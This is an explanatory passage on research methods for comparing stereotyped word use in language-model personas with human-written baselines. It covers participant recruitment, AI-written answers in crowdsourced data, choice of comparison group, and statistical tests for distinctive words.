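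Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in newer models as long as developers train them to predict online text that is rarely linked to its author's identity. Their data cannot test this prediction. In a more recent study of a related question, *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared five open models with 193 people on stereotypes of 50 groups. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and historically privileged groups more positively.

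The newer study supports the broader concern that models misrepresent some groups more than others, but it does not replicate the earlier result. Its participants judged groups rather than describing themselves, and the data were ratings instead of written answers. The direction of its ratings also differs from what word counts might suggest, since the marked words in GPT-4's personas were mostly positive. The two findings do not contradict each other because they come from different models, and even a single model could plausibly write flattering portraits of a group and still give it low ratings.

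### Who volunteers

A hundred members of a group on Prolific are online, speak English and have time for small paid tasks, so they are not a random sample of that group. Wang and colleagues published their writers' ages, and the differences are large.

| Identity | Members under 35 | Outsiders under 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 18 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Black man | 49 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Non-binary person | 81 of 100 | 49 of 100 |

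Comparing Black women's self-descriptions with Black men's would therefore also compare older writers with younger ones. If the word "grandchildren" distinguished the women's text from the men's, age might be the whole explanation. The same problem affects comparisons between members of a group and outsiders. If a model writes like someone in their forties, its text about a non-binary person could resemble an outsider's simply because the non-binary writers were young.

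"Outsider" also covers very different people. Of the 100 who imitated Black people, 84 were White. Those who imitated White people included 48 Black, 28 Asian and 20 Hispanic writers, and some people chose more than one category. Nearly half of those who imitated White men were White themselves, so they were outsiders only by gender. Kambhatla and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only race. Researchers running a new study should set quotas for age and gender within each group and report which outsiders they recruited.

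### What writers think the researcher wants

People adapt their writing to what they think the reader wants. In *The Demands of Diversity Messages*, Kirby argues that messages celebrating group differences can lead members of racial minorities to stereotype themselves strategically, because they expect to gain from it. Kirby writes about the workplace, but a recruitment notice about "celebrating diverse voices" could have the same effect on the people who write the baseline. They would use more words about heritage and culture when describing themselves, and a model's portrayal would look closer to the human text than it should.

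The amount of text requested matters too. *In your own words* (2026) asked 1,004 people on Prolific to describe their race, gender and sexual orientation. In pilot tests, people gave brief answers, often a single word, when the questions did not ask for longer ones. Someone who would have written only "Black" may add sentences just to meet a request for length. The survey also asked people how their own description compared with how others saw them. A baseline study could use this question to learn which words members of a group regard as other people's view of them.

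Telling outsiders to be convincing encourages them to use familiar stereotypes, while knowing that a researcher will read the text may lead them to leave out the ugliest ones. Hints about what others have written can also increase stereotyping. In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher found stereotyped patterns in the words crowdworkers chose for pictures of people, and these patterns grew stronger when the task involved an image's "popular tags". Researchers should therefore be wary of showing writers a sample answer, even to illustrate length.

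### AI-written answers in the human data

Crowdworkers can paste the prompt into a chatbot and submit the result as their own. The human baseline then contains model text, which makes people and models look more alike. Suppose that people use "resilient" twice per 10,000 words about Black women and a model uses it 20 times (these are invented rates). The true ratio of model to human use is 10. If the model wrote a tenth of the words in the baseline, the baseline rate would rise to 3.8 and the ratio would fall to about 5. If it wrote four fifths, the ratio would fall to about 1.2.

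How many participants use AI to write their answers depends above all on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They found signs of AI help from under 10 percent of participants on Prolific and over 80 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Every participant had an approval rating above 98 percent, so a good rating does not protect against AI use. The consent form had also warned participants that the researchers would record what they typed.

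These figures include anyone with at least one suspect answer, even people who may only have used a chatbot to polish their grammar. Xu and Malkin also could not be certain who had used AI. They cite earlier estimates, based on different tasks and methods, that range from about a fifth to nearly half of participants.

People may use AI less when answering questions about identity. A researcher on the Wang study read 800 of the human answers and judged that AI had probably written 32 (4 percent). Wang and colleagues suspect that many people wanted to answer for themselves, since the replies were full of personal and emotional stories.

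The 32 answers that looked AI-written were spread unevenly. They included 13 of the 200 that men wrote as themselves or as women, but none of the corresponding 200 from women. Words that a model uses often would therefore enter men's self-descriptions but not women's, and could be mistaken for a difference between the sexes. Among the answers about being non-binary, six from outsiders and two from members looked AI-written. The nearest-neighbour measure is especially sensitive to this, because a few AI-written answers in the outsiders' set could be the closest match for many of the model's. Wang and colleagues kept these answers because neither text distances nor completion times reliably separated them from the rest. The 16 of 24 result for non-binary people may therefore be partly due to AI-written text in the human data.

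Other researchers have had similar difficulty. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that others had missed them. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Just over half of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, and six kept them without special treatment.

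Excluding answers because of their style is a particular mistake in a study of word use. If researchers throw out human texts that contain "resilience" or "tapestry" because they sound like a chatbot, the remaining texts will contain fewer of those words, and the model will appear more distinctive than it is. Some people now write this way unaided. Xu and Malkin cite evidence that words chatbots often use, such as "delve", have become more common in people's own language. Researchers should decide whether to exclude an answer based on how the person produced it.

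Records of keystrokes and pasting serve this purpose better. Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign of AI use, though people may also paste a draft they wrote in a word processor. Preventing AI use is harder than recording it. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, but they flagged fewer than five of another 50 who weren't asked, so the difference could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the quality of the data.

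Paste records may also miss AI agents that fill in the form themselves through a web browser. Xu and Malkin saw no such agents among their participants in 2025. In their own trials with agents based on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people, but their behaviour varied. A direct question about AI use is therefore worth including, though it will not catch everyone.

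Text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 largely avoids the problem of human writers using a model for their answers. Kambhatla and colleagues published their study five months earlier, so their texts are unusually valuable as a baseline despite their narrow coverage. For newly collected text, researchers should report the gap between groups both with and without the answers suspected of being model-written, and how many answers they excluded from each group of writers.

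## Choosing the demographic group to compare against

A word is distinctive only relative to another set of texts, so the list of marked words depends on the comparison group. Cheng and colleagues chose White people and men as comparison groups based on markedness, a theory that began in the study of speech sounds.

### From speech sounds to social groups

The linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy introduced markedness in the 1930s to describe pairs of sounds that differ by one feature, such as "d", which uses the voice, and "t", which does not. He called the sound with the feature marked and the sound without it unmarked. German speakers use only the unmarked "t" at the end of a word, so "Rad" (wheel) and "Rat" (advice) sound the same.

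Roman Jakobson extended the idea to grammar. As Bybee explains in *Markedness*, an unmarked form can have two meanings. "Poet" can refer to a writer of either sex, or to a man when it contrasts with "poetess", which can only refer to a woman. The unmarked form also often has no ending, as in the English singular.

Linda Waugh's *Marked and unmarked* (1982) applied markedness to social categories such as gender and race. "American" can mean any citizen but often brings a White one to mind. *Words Matter* (2020) describes how talk of "Americans" can leave out "hyphenated" Americans, such as Asian-Americans, until being White and being American seem the same. Dominant groups often have no label of their own, and other groups sometimes respond by giving them one, such as "cisgender" for people who are not transgender.

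Brekhus (1998), in *Sociology of the unmarked*, argued that sociologists pay most attention to groups that already stand out, and so reinforce the common view of who is ordinary and who is different.

Bybee complains that linguists now often use "marked" to mean little more than "unusual". Word-counting methods stretch the term further by calling a word marked if it passes a significance test. The test can produce such words whichever group is the default. Markedness theory can justify the choice of comparison group, but not the claim that the resulting words are stereotypes.

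### Why White people and men

Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that White people and men are the unmarked groups in web data, and that models trained on such data equate being White with being American. English-language models learn largely from the web, so they may well have the same defaults. However, the cited studies of models tested systems that link images with text, not chatbots.

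In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) looked for the demographic groups that five small language models from 2024 default to. For each of 100 social scenarios, the models wrote a reply from a character called Blake to a character called Alex. One version of the prompt gave no demographic information, and the others labelled both characters by race, gender or another trait. Tan and Lee measured how far each label shifted the meaning of the reply. The label that shifted it least is the best guess at the group the model defaults to when the prompt gives no label.

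For Blake's race, the closest label was "Caucasian" in three of the five models. For Blake's gender, it was "male" in two models and "female" in two others. These results modestly support treating White people as the default and weakly support treating men as the default. The result for disability was much clearer, with "abled" closest in all five models. These measurements concern the meaning of whole replies, so counting individual words could give a different answer.

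*The Personality Trap* (2026) also found that the default gender varies by model. Models invented personas from personality test answers that included no demographic details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women, while two Llama models produced more men. About 29 percent of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary. These models are now old, so anyone who relies on a default should check it in the model under study.

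### Other countries, languages and topics

The default also depends on the country. A Japanese newspaper is more likely to mention that someone is a White American than that someone is Japanese. In India, religion or caste may matter more than any contrast with White people. The same label can also mean different things, as "Asian" usually suggests South Asia in Britain and often East Asia in the United States. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that social categories depend on context and say their method can use other defaults, but they analysed only English text and American stereotypes.

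In some languages, adjectives change form with gender. A Spanish writer describes a delicate woman as "delicada" and a delicate man as "delicado". If a researcher compares women with men and treats these as different words, many feminine adjectives will become marked words for women. Converting each word to its dictionary form first prevents this.

Defaults can also vary by topic, as they do in grammar. Bybee gives the example of Frisian, in which speakers who make an irregular noun regular usually model it on the singular, but use the plural for things that people mostly meet in pairs or groups, such as horns and tears. Similarly, the phrase "male nurse" implies that nurses are women by default, so women may be the better comparison group in a study of stories about nurses. *Marked Pedagogies* extends the idea beyond demographic groups to students' performance, motivation and learning needs,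 where the default is whatever a school expects of a typical or successful student.

### Four possible comparisons

A researcher can compare a target group with a dominant group, with all other groups pooled, with each other group in turn, or with text from a prompt that has no identity label. In an invented example, a model writes equal amounts of text about Asian, Black, Latino and White people. It uses "heritage" 30 times per 10,000 words for each of the first three groups, 3 times for White people and 5 times when the prompt has no label.

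| Comparison text | Asian rate divided by comparison rate | White rate divided by comparison rate |
|---|---|---|
| White personas | 30 / 3 = 10 | – |
| The other three groups, pooled | 30 / 21 = 1.43 | 3 / 30 = 0.1 |
| Each other group in turn | 10 (White), 1 (Black), 1 (Latino) | 0.1 (each group) |
| Personas with no label | 30 / 5 = 6 | 3 / 5 = 0.6 |

Comparing with a dominant group gives the largest ratio for Asian personas, but it cannot show whether "heritage" is specific to them, because Black and Latino personas would have the same ratio of 10.

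Pooling hides words that several groups share. The pooled rate is 21, the average of 30, 30 and 3, so the Asian rate looks only slightly high. With 10,000 words per group, the simplest form of the z-score is 3.8 against White personas but only 1.6 against the pool, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The word would then be missing from the Asian, Black and Latino lists. A researcher who also looks for words the model rarely uses for White personas would still find it.

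Cheng and colleagues checked their main method with something close to pooling. They trained classifiers to distinguish each group's personas from all the others, and the classifiers' most important words overlapped considerably with the marked words. But the results sometimes differed. In GPT-3.5's texts, "heritage" was a marked word for both Middle Eastern and Latine personas when compared with White ones, but it was among the classifier's ten most important words for Latine personas and not for Middle Eastern ones. Pooling may not be the only reason for this difference, because a top-ten list is stricter than a significance test.

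Comparing every pair of groups shows most clearly that three groups share "heritage" and one does not. The disadvantage is that the number of comparisons rises from 6 with four groups to 105 with the 15 groups in *Marked Personas*, and each comparison has its own word list and chance findings. Pairwise comparison is more practical for a short list of words that the researcher chose in advance.

Comparing against text without a label has the advantage of making every group, including White people, a target group. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) took this approach, dividing a word's probability in text about a group by its probability in text about no particular group. But the result mixes the effect of naming that group with the effect of naming any group, because any label makes identity a topic. Unlabelled text is also not neutral. If a model usually writes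 about women when the prompt gives no gender, women will seem to have few distinctive words and men many.

For English text about Americans, White people are a reasonable main comparison group, as long as the researcher also compares the most important words across every pair of groups. Unlabelled text is then most useful for checking whether the model treats White people as the default.

### Intersecting identities

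Identities that combine race and gender have two default comparison groups, so a word counts as marked for Asian women only if it passes the test against both White people of all genders and men of all races. This removes many words that distinguish Asian women from only one of these groups.

Cheng and colleagues say that the rule accounts for patterns that arise uniquely at the intersection of two identities. But the rule does not isolate those patterns, since their list for Asian women includes "her", which is common in texts about women of any race, and "asian", which is common in texts about Asian people of any gender.

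Both words pass because the comparison groups are mixed. Only a third of the White personas are women. If "her" occurs 300 times per 10,000 words about women and never otherwise, its average rate in the White texts is 100, and its rate for Asian women is three times as high. Only a fifth of the men are Asian, so a word that is equally common for all Asian people and absent elsewhere is five times as frequent for Asian women as for all men. Accordingly, "heritage" is a top word for Asian women, Asian men and Asian nonbinary people in the lists by Lutz and colleagues.

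A stricter test would compare Asian women with White women and with Asian men. "Her" would fail the first comparison and "asian" the second. Even this test does not isolate what is unique to Asian women, because race and gender may each contribute separately. Suppose that "delicate" has these invented rates per 10,000 words:

| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2 | 6 | 3 |
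| Asian | 4 | 12 | 3 |

Asian women have the highest rate and pass both comparisons, but the separate effects of gender and race fully account for their rate. The model uses the word three times as often for women as for men of the same race, and twice as often for Asian people as for White people of the same gender. Multiplying the rate for White men, 2, by 3 and by 2 gives 12, which is the rate for Asian women. If their rate were 24, the gender ratio would be 6 among Asian people and 3 among White people, and the extra factor of 2 would be due to the combination of race and gender.

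The stereotype may be harmful in either case, since a reader still sees "delicate" 12 times. The distinction matters for a claim that the model treats Asian women differently than one would predict from its treatment of women and of Asian people. Testing whether the model does this more than people do requires eight sets of texts, four written by the model and four by people.

### Does the default determine the conclusion?

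If researchers look for marked words only in texts about people who are not White, only those people can turn out to be marked. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, listing as a limitation that their method requires a researcher to define the default in advance instead of discovering it from the text. They also note that every prompt in the study names a group. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the default usually goes unnamed. Including "White man" in a prompt signals that race is relevant, which may be why the White man in GPT-4's text mentions his pale skin.

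In *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, Johfre and Freese (2021) raise a similar objection to statistical tables in the social sciences. In two leading journals, 92 percent of tables with a race variable and 76 percent of those with a gender variable used the dominant group as the point of comparison. Johfre and Freese argue that this makes the dominant group look normal and the others like deviations. They cite an experiment in which reading that "girls are as good as boys at math" increased gender stereotyping, because the sentence treats boys as the standard.

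In the regressions that Johfre and Freese discuss, changing the reference group does not change the estimates, and a reader can compare any two groups by subtracting one coefficient from the other. Lists of marked words do not allow this. A list of words that separate Asian personas from White ones and a list that separates Black personas from White ones do not show which words separate Asian personas from Black ones. The choice of comparison group therefore matters more for word lists than for regression tables. Johfre and Freese urge caution about using a dominant group as the reference, but accept it where there is a good theoretical reason. Markedness may be such a reason for English text about Americans.

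A researcher can also test how much the choice of comparison group matters. Brekhus suggests reversing the usual pattern, marking every category, and looking from several vantage points, all of which are easy to do with word counts. Reversing the comparison turns a ratio of 10 into 0.1 and shows which words are distinctive of White people.

Cheng and colleagues also published word lists for White personas, which show why reversing the comparison is worthwhile. The words that distinguished ChatGPT's White personas in 2023 included "hiking", "camping", "golf" and "finance". The analysis treated White people as the default, but the model still portrayed them as a recognizable type. Changing the comparison group would also separate words that distinguish several groups from White people, such as "heritage", from any words that distinguish Asian women from everybody else.

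Some measures need no comparison group. Lutz and colleagues measured how much the self-descriptions within each group varied in meaning. Those of nonbinary personas were significantly more alike, while those of men were among the most varied. Descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also varied less than those of other racial and ethnic groups. The choice of White people and men as defaults cannot have produced these differences. But the differences show how similar the descriptions are, not how stereotyped they are, so they support only part of the argument.

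### The same comparison for people and models

Researchers must use the same comparison group when they measure the gap between groups in human text and in model text. Suppose that people use "heritage" at the same rates as the model in the earlier example. If a researcher compares the model's Asian personas with its White ones, but compares Asian people's texts with the pooled texts of all other groups, the ratio is 10 for the model and 1.43 for people. The model would then wrongly appear to exaggerate the difference sevenfold.

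Pooling can cause this error even when both comparisons use the same groups. If 70 percent of the words in the human pool come from White writers, the pooled rate falls from 21 to 11.1 and the human ratio rises to 2.7. The model's ratio is still 1.43 because its pool has equal amounts of text for each group, so people would seem to stereotype more than the model. Averaging the groups' rates with equal weight avoids the problem.

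The available human text may limit the choice of comparison group. Kambhatla and colleagues collected texts only from Black and White people, so a study that uses those texts has to use White people as the comparison group in the model's text too, with the same mix of genders on both sides. An unlabelled comparison group is harder to match, because a model's unlabelled persona has no assigned identity, while a person who describes herself without a label still has a race and a gender. The closest human equivalent is to ask a mixed group of writers to imagine and describe any person they choose.

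## Scoring distinctive words and testing them against chance

Even two sets of texts about the same group will differ in how often they use almost every word. So after choosing a comparison group, a researcher ranks words by how strongly they separate the two groups and estimates which differences would reappear in a new set of texts.

Cheng and colleagues took their method for this from political science. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, tried many ways of finding the words that distinguish Democrats' speeches from Republicans' in the US Senate. Their main example was speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. Readers know roughly what each party says on that topic, so they can judge whether a list of words makes sense.

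### Why simple scores pick the wrong words

The simplest score subtracts one group's count of a word from the other's, which mostly measures who wrote more. Dividing each count by that group's total number of words fixes this, but very common words then fill the top of the list. In the Senate speeches, "to", "my", "and" and "for" came out as Democratic, and "the", "of", "not" and "be" as Republican. This happens because a common word's share of the text varies more, in absolute terms, from one sample to the next. A word that makes up 5 percent of a text can easily gain or lose a few tenths of a percentage point by chance, while the share of a word that makes up 0.05 percent changes much less.

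Monroe and colleagues argue that the problem is word frequency, and that the many researchers who delete function words such as "the" and "of" have misdiagnosed it. Deleting function words would remove "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, but would keep "Senate", which ranked as Democratic only because senators use it so often.

Ratios have the opposite weakness, because they favor rare words. The *odds* of a word are its share of the text divided by the share of all other words. When talking about abortion, Republicans had 5.4 times the Democrats' odds of using a form of "baby", which is informative, but they also had 7.4 times the odds of using "April". Taking the logarithm makes the score symmetric, so that doubling the odds gives 0.69 and halving them gives −0.69, but it still favors rare words. One or two extra uses can multiply a rare word's ratio, and a word that only one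 side uses has an infinite ratio. Monroe and colleagues added half an occurrence to every count to avoid infinities, but still got lists topped by odd words such as "Chinese" and "bankruptcy". Setting a minimum count doesn't solve the problem, because the list then fills with words just above the minimum.

Some studies of model-written self-descriptions use *tf-idf*, a score from document search. It multiplies a word's share of a document by the logarithm of 1/d, where d is the fraction of documents that contain the word. If a study combines all the texts about each group into one document, there are only two documents, and any word that occurs in both has d = 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the word scores zero even if it is far more common in one document than in the other. Only words absent from one document get a nonzero score, and many of those are rare. Without the logarithm, tf-idf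 gave nearly the same results for the Senate as subtracting proportions. Treating each text as its own document avoids the zeros, but the score still doesn't account for chance.

The invented counts below show the problem for two sets of 9,000 words each. The last column divides the log-odds ratio by its standard error.

| Word | Target count | Comparison count | Difference | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
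|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 530 | 490 | 40 | 0.08 | 1.33 |
| graceful | 30 | 5 | 25 | 1.79 | 3.72 |
| heirloom | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1.95 | 1.82 |

"The" has the largest difference and "heirloom" the largest ratio, but only "graceful" passes the usual threshold of 1.96.

### The log-odds ratio, its variance and the z-score

Monroe and colleagues combine the log-odds ratio with a *prior*, a set of imaginary word counts that the researcher adds to the real counts from both sets of text before calculating the ratio. They take these imaginary counts from general usage, so "the" gets a large count and "heirloom" a tiny one. The full name is an informative Dirichlet prior, after the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to 1.

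For each word, the log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

Its variance is approximately

σ² ≈ 1 / (y₁ + a) + 1 / (y₂ + a)

and the z-score is

z = δ / σ

The symbols have these meanings:

- y₁ and y₂ are the number of times the word occurs in texts about the target group and the comparison group.
- n₁ and n₂ are the total number of words in each set of texts.
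- a is the prior count for this word, and A is the sum of the prior counts for all words.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- σ, the square root of the variance, is the standard error of δ.

Each fraction in the first formula is the odds of the word in one set of texts, after adding the prior. The variance depends almost entirely on the smaller of the two counts. If the word occurs five times in the comparison texts, one more or one fewer occurrence changes the ratio a lot, and the term 1/5 reflects that. The exact formula has two more terms for the counts of all other words, but they are too small to matter unless the texts are very short.

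Suppose "graceful" occurs 30 times in 9,000 words about the target group and 5 times in 9,000 words about the comparison group, as in the table, and the prior contains it once in 1,000 words. Adding the prior counts gives target odds of 31/9,969 and comparison odds of 6/9,994, so the log-odds ratio is 1.64. The variance is 1/31 + 1/6, or 0.199, and the standard error is 0.446. The z-score is the log-odds ratio divided by the standard error, or about 3.69 using unrounded figures.

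In the Senate speeches, dividing by the standard error produced more sensible word lists, in which Republicans spoke of the baby and Democrats spoke of the woman and her right to choose. A few function words were still too prominent. Adding the informative prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the 20 most Republican words and brought in "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary".

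### The size of the prior can decide the result

The table repeats the example's calculation with priors of different sizes, keeping the word's rate at one occurrence per 1,000 words.

| Prior | Log-odds ratio | The same as a plain ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.79 | 6.0 | 3.72 |
| 1 in 1,000 words | 1.64 | 5.2 | 3.69 |
| 10 in 10,000 words | 0.98 | 2.7 | 3.24 |
| 100 in 100,000 words | 0.21 | 1.2 | 1.63 |

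With the largest prior, the word is no longer significant, even though the texts are the same. The 100 imaginary occurrences on each side far outnumber the 30 and 5 real ones. Monroe and colleagues intend the prior to work this way, so that a word needs strong evidence to count as distinctive. But they derived the variance by assuming that a word's real count is much larger than its prior count. That assumption fails here, so the 1.96 cutoff no longer corresponds to the usual 5% significance level.

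A prior can also be too small. If a word occurs 30 times in the target texts and never in the comparison texts, a prior count of 1 gives it a z-score of 3.38. With a prior count of 0.05, the log-odds ratio rises to about 6.4, but the variance now includes 1/0.05, or 20, and the z-score falls to 1.43. The usage example for *fightin_words*, a Python package that implements the method, uses a prior of 0.05 for every word. *tidylo*, an R package, estimates its prior from the data by default. Two researchers who both report using "the Fightin' Words method" may therefore get different lists from the same texts.

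In the Senate study, the prior amounted to 500 words per party per day, roughly what a party spoke on an average topic. Cheng and colleagues used the other texts in their dataset as the prior. For the comparison of GPT-4's 90 personas of Asian women with its 270 White personas, that left 990 texts. If the word counts from those texts were used unscaled, the prior was about eleven times as large as the set of texts about Asian women, close to the last row of the table. That would make the method strict, and the published lists are consistent with this. The full list for GPT-4's Asian personas has only 27 words. (One of them is "an", presumably because it comes before "Asian".) Words that pass such a test, such as "petite" and "delicate", differ greatly in frequency between the groups, but a word missing from the list may still differ considerably.

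Anyone publishing a list of marked words should give the source and total size of the prior, and show how the list changes when the prior is ten times smaller and ten times larger. They should also report the log-odds ratio without a prior. A reader who sees only the ratio with the prior, 0.21, will conclude that the model uses the word about 1.2 times as often for the target group, when it actually uses it six times as often.

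### Words come in clusters

The z-score has a more serious problem that no prior solves. Its variance formula assumes that each word in a text is drawn independently, but a person or model who has written "Maria" once in a story will probably write it again. Thirty occurrences of a name may come from only three stories, in which case they are closer to three pieces of evidence than to thirty.

Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, showed how much this matters by comparing texts that had no systematic difference. He randomly divided 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, into two halves and applied the chi-squared test, a standard test for differences in counts. If words occurred independently of one another, the quantity he measured would average 0.5. For the ten most common words it averaged 18.8, and it stayed well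 above 0.5 even for words as rare as "chandelier". He found significant differences for many words, including most of the common ones.

*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from British fiction. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in books by men, all in a single book, and 169 times in books by women. Only 5 of the 409 books contain the name. The chi-squared test puts the probability of such a difference arising by chance below 0.0001, whereas a test that treats each book as one observation puts it at 0.78.

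Lijffijt and colleagues also ran a larger version of Kilgarriff's experiment, randomly splitting 400 texts into two sets of 200 and repeating this 500 times. Since the sets differ only by chance, a sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 about 5 percent of the time, below 0.1 about 10 percent of the time, and so on. They checked whether the p-values followed this pattern for each of 3,302 words. The chi-squared test failed for 57.6 percent of the words and the log-likelihood test, its usual alternative, for 65 percent. The best tests based on whole texts failed for 3.6 percent, all of them infrequent words concentrated in few texts. When they shuffled single words instead of texts, the chi-squared test no longer gave p-values that were too low for any word, so the clustering of words within texts explains the failure.

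They did not test the z-score from *Fightin' Words*, but Monroe and colleagues note that, without an informative prior, it selects nearly the same words as a chi-squared test. The z-score therefore shares the chi-squared test's weakness. A strong prior partly offsets this by lowering the scores, but it does so for clustered and evenly spread words alike.

False findings of this kind can look meaningful. Men in the fiction collection used "back", "down", "out" and "up" significantly more often than women according to the chi-squared test, but not according to the test over texts. As Lijffijt and colleagues point out, a researcher could easily have taken this for a discovery about men and spatial orientation. The risk is at least as great in a study of stereotypes, because almost any word can be connected to some image of a group.

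Kilgarriff concludes that hypothesis tests are rarely useful for large collections of text. Koplenig (2019), in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, agrees that the classical tests are inappropriate, but sees a need for a way to judge whether a difference is due to more than chance. Lijffijt and colleagues reply to Kilgarriff that one false assumption does not rule out tests based on better assumptions, and they recommend treating texts as the independent units.

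This assumption is better founded for model-written text than for most collections. A model that answers the same prompt 90 times in separate conversations produces 90 independent draws from a population that a researcher can describe exactly: everything this model would write from this prompt at this temperature. The books in the British National Corpus, by contrast, were not drawn at random from all possible books. The words within each model answer still depend on one another. For human text, the independent unit is the writer, so texts by the same person have to stay together in the analysis.

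### Counting texts instead of words

An easy remedy is to count how many texts contain a word, ignoring repetitions within a text. Egbert and Biber (2018) proposed this in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses* and called it *text dispersion keyness*, where "keyness" means how characteristic a word is of a collection. They compared it with four other methods on travel blogs and judged that it gave the best lists, with words that were both distinctive of the blogs and widespread among them. The widely used *KeyWords* program in WordSmith Tools now offers it as an option.

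In an invented example, a model writes 30 stories of 300 words about each group, again 9,000 words in total for each. "Graceful" occurs once in each of the 30 stories about the target group and once in five of the stories about the comparison group. "Maria" occurs ten times in each of three target stories and five times in one comparison story. Both words have counts of 30 and 5, so they have the same z-score. Counting the stories that contain each word instead gives 30 against 5 for "graceful" and 3 against 1 for "Maria".

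Ignoring repetitions loses little information in short personas, because most content words occur only once or twice in 100 words. The method works less well for long texts. If every 3,000-word story contains "strong" at least once, the count is the same for both groups even if one group's stories use it five times as often. Longer texts are also more likely to contain any given word, so the texts about the two groups need to be similar in length.

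### Resampling texts within prompts

*Permutation tests* keep the full counts and still treat the text as the unit. The idea is to see how large a difference would arise if the group labels meant nothing. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, describes the procedure for two collections of documents and suggests shuffling separately within each type of document, for instance tweets and newspaper articles. The same idea works for prompts:

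1. For each text, record the prompt, the group, the total number of words and the count of every word of interest.
2. Within each prompt, calculate the log-odds ratio between the groups, with a small prior to avoid zeros. Average the results over the prompts.
3. Within each prompt, shuffle the group labels among whole texts, keeping the number of texts per group the same.
4. Recalculate the average for every word from the shuffled labels.
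5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. Count the shuffles that gave a result as high as the real one or higher, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. Do the same for results as low or lower. Double the smaller of the two figures to get the p-value.

For "Maria", a shuffle produces a difference as large as the real one whenever the three stories with ten uses land in the same group. That happens in about 24 percent of shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.24. To match the real difference for "graceful", a shuffle would have to put 30 of the 35 stories that contain the word into one group and 5 into the other, which practically never happens.

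If each person wrote about both groups, as Kambhatla and colleagues' crowdworkers did, the shuffle should instead randomly swap the two group labels within each writer's texts.

The permutation test checks whether the texts about the two groups come from the same distribution, including their lengths. If a model writes longer or more varied texts about one group, the p-values can be somewhat inaccurate even when the word is equally frequent in both. Using equal numbers of texts per group limits this error.

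A *bootstrap* estimates how precisely the texts determine the size of the difference. For each group and prompt, the researcher draws texts at random, putting each one back, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some texts appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher calculates the average log-odds ratio from the new sample and repeats the process, perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results forms a confidence interval. Lijffijt and colleagues also use the bootstrap as a test by counting how often the resampled frequency in one collection exceeds that in the other.

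Neither procedure can show what would happen with different prompts, because both reuse the prompts in the study. A researcher with hundreds of prompts could resample the prompts too. *Marked Personas* has six, so leaving out one at a time and checking whether the result holds is more informative than resampling them.

### Testing thousands of words

A collection of personas may contain 5,000 different words. Even if none of them truly differed between the groups and the test worked perfectly, about 250 would pass at the usual 5 percent significance level. About half of these would look like marked words for the target group. The words on a group's list that suggest a stereotype could all come from these 250.

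The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 5,000 words, a p-value has to be below 0.05/5,000, or 0.00001. This keeps the probability of even one false finding below 5 percent, but it misses many real differences.

Researchers who can tolerate a few false words on a long list usually control the *false discovery rate* instead, the expected share of false findings among all findings. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times the acceptable share. With 5,000 words and an acceptable share of 5 percent, the limit for the 100th smallest p-value is 100/5,000 × 0.05, or 0.001. If that is the largest p-value within its limit, the first 100 words all count as significant, and about five or fewer of them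 are probably false. Lijffijt and colleagues used this correction to compare fiction by men and women, and found 74 words that differed among those occurring at least 5,000 times in each group.

The correction determines how many shuffles a permutation test needs. With N shuffles, the smallest p-value the procedure above can give is 2/(N + 1). Reaching 0.00001, the threshold for a Bonferroni correction over 5,000 words, therefore takes at least 199,999 shuffles. The instructions for *Bootstrap Test*, the software accompanying Lijffijt and colleagues' work, suggest 9,999 samples, which is enough for testing one word but not for this correction. Mildenberger saves time by running a few thousand shuffles for all words and then continuing only with those whose p-values are small.

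Testing fewer words also helps. A researcher who chooses 20 words in advance, from earlier studies or from half of the texts, needs to meet a threshold of only 0.0025. Dropping rare words, such as those that occur fewer than ten times in both groups combined, removes tests that had little chance of reaching significance.

Cheng and colleagues applied the threshold of 1.96 to each word separately. The double comparison for groups such as Asian women gives some protection against false findings, though less than two independent tests would, because both comparisons use the same target texts. Researchers can check how many false findings such a procedure yields by repeating Kilgarriff's experiment on their own data. They would randomly divide the texts about a single group into two halves and count the words that the procedure identifies as distinguishing one half from the other, all of which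 are false findings.

### Significance can be bought

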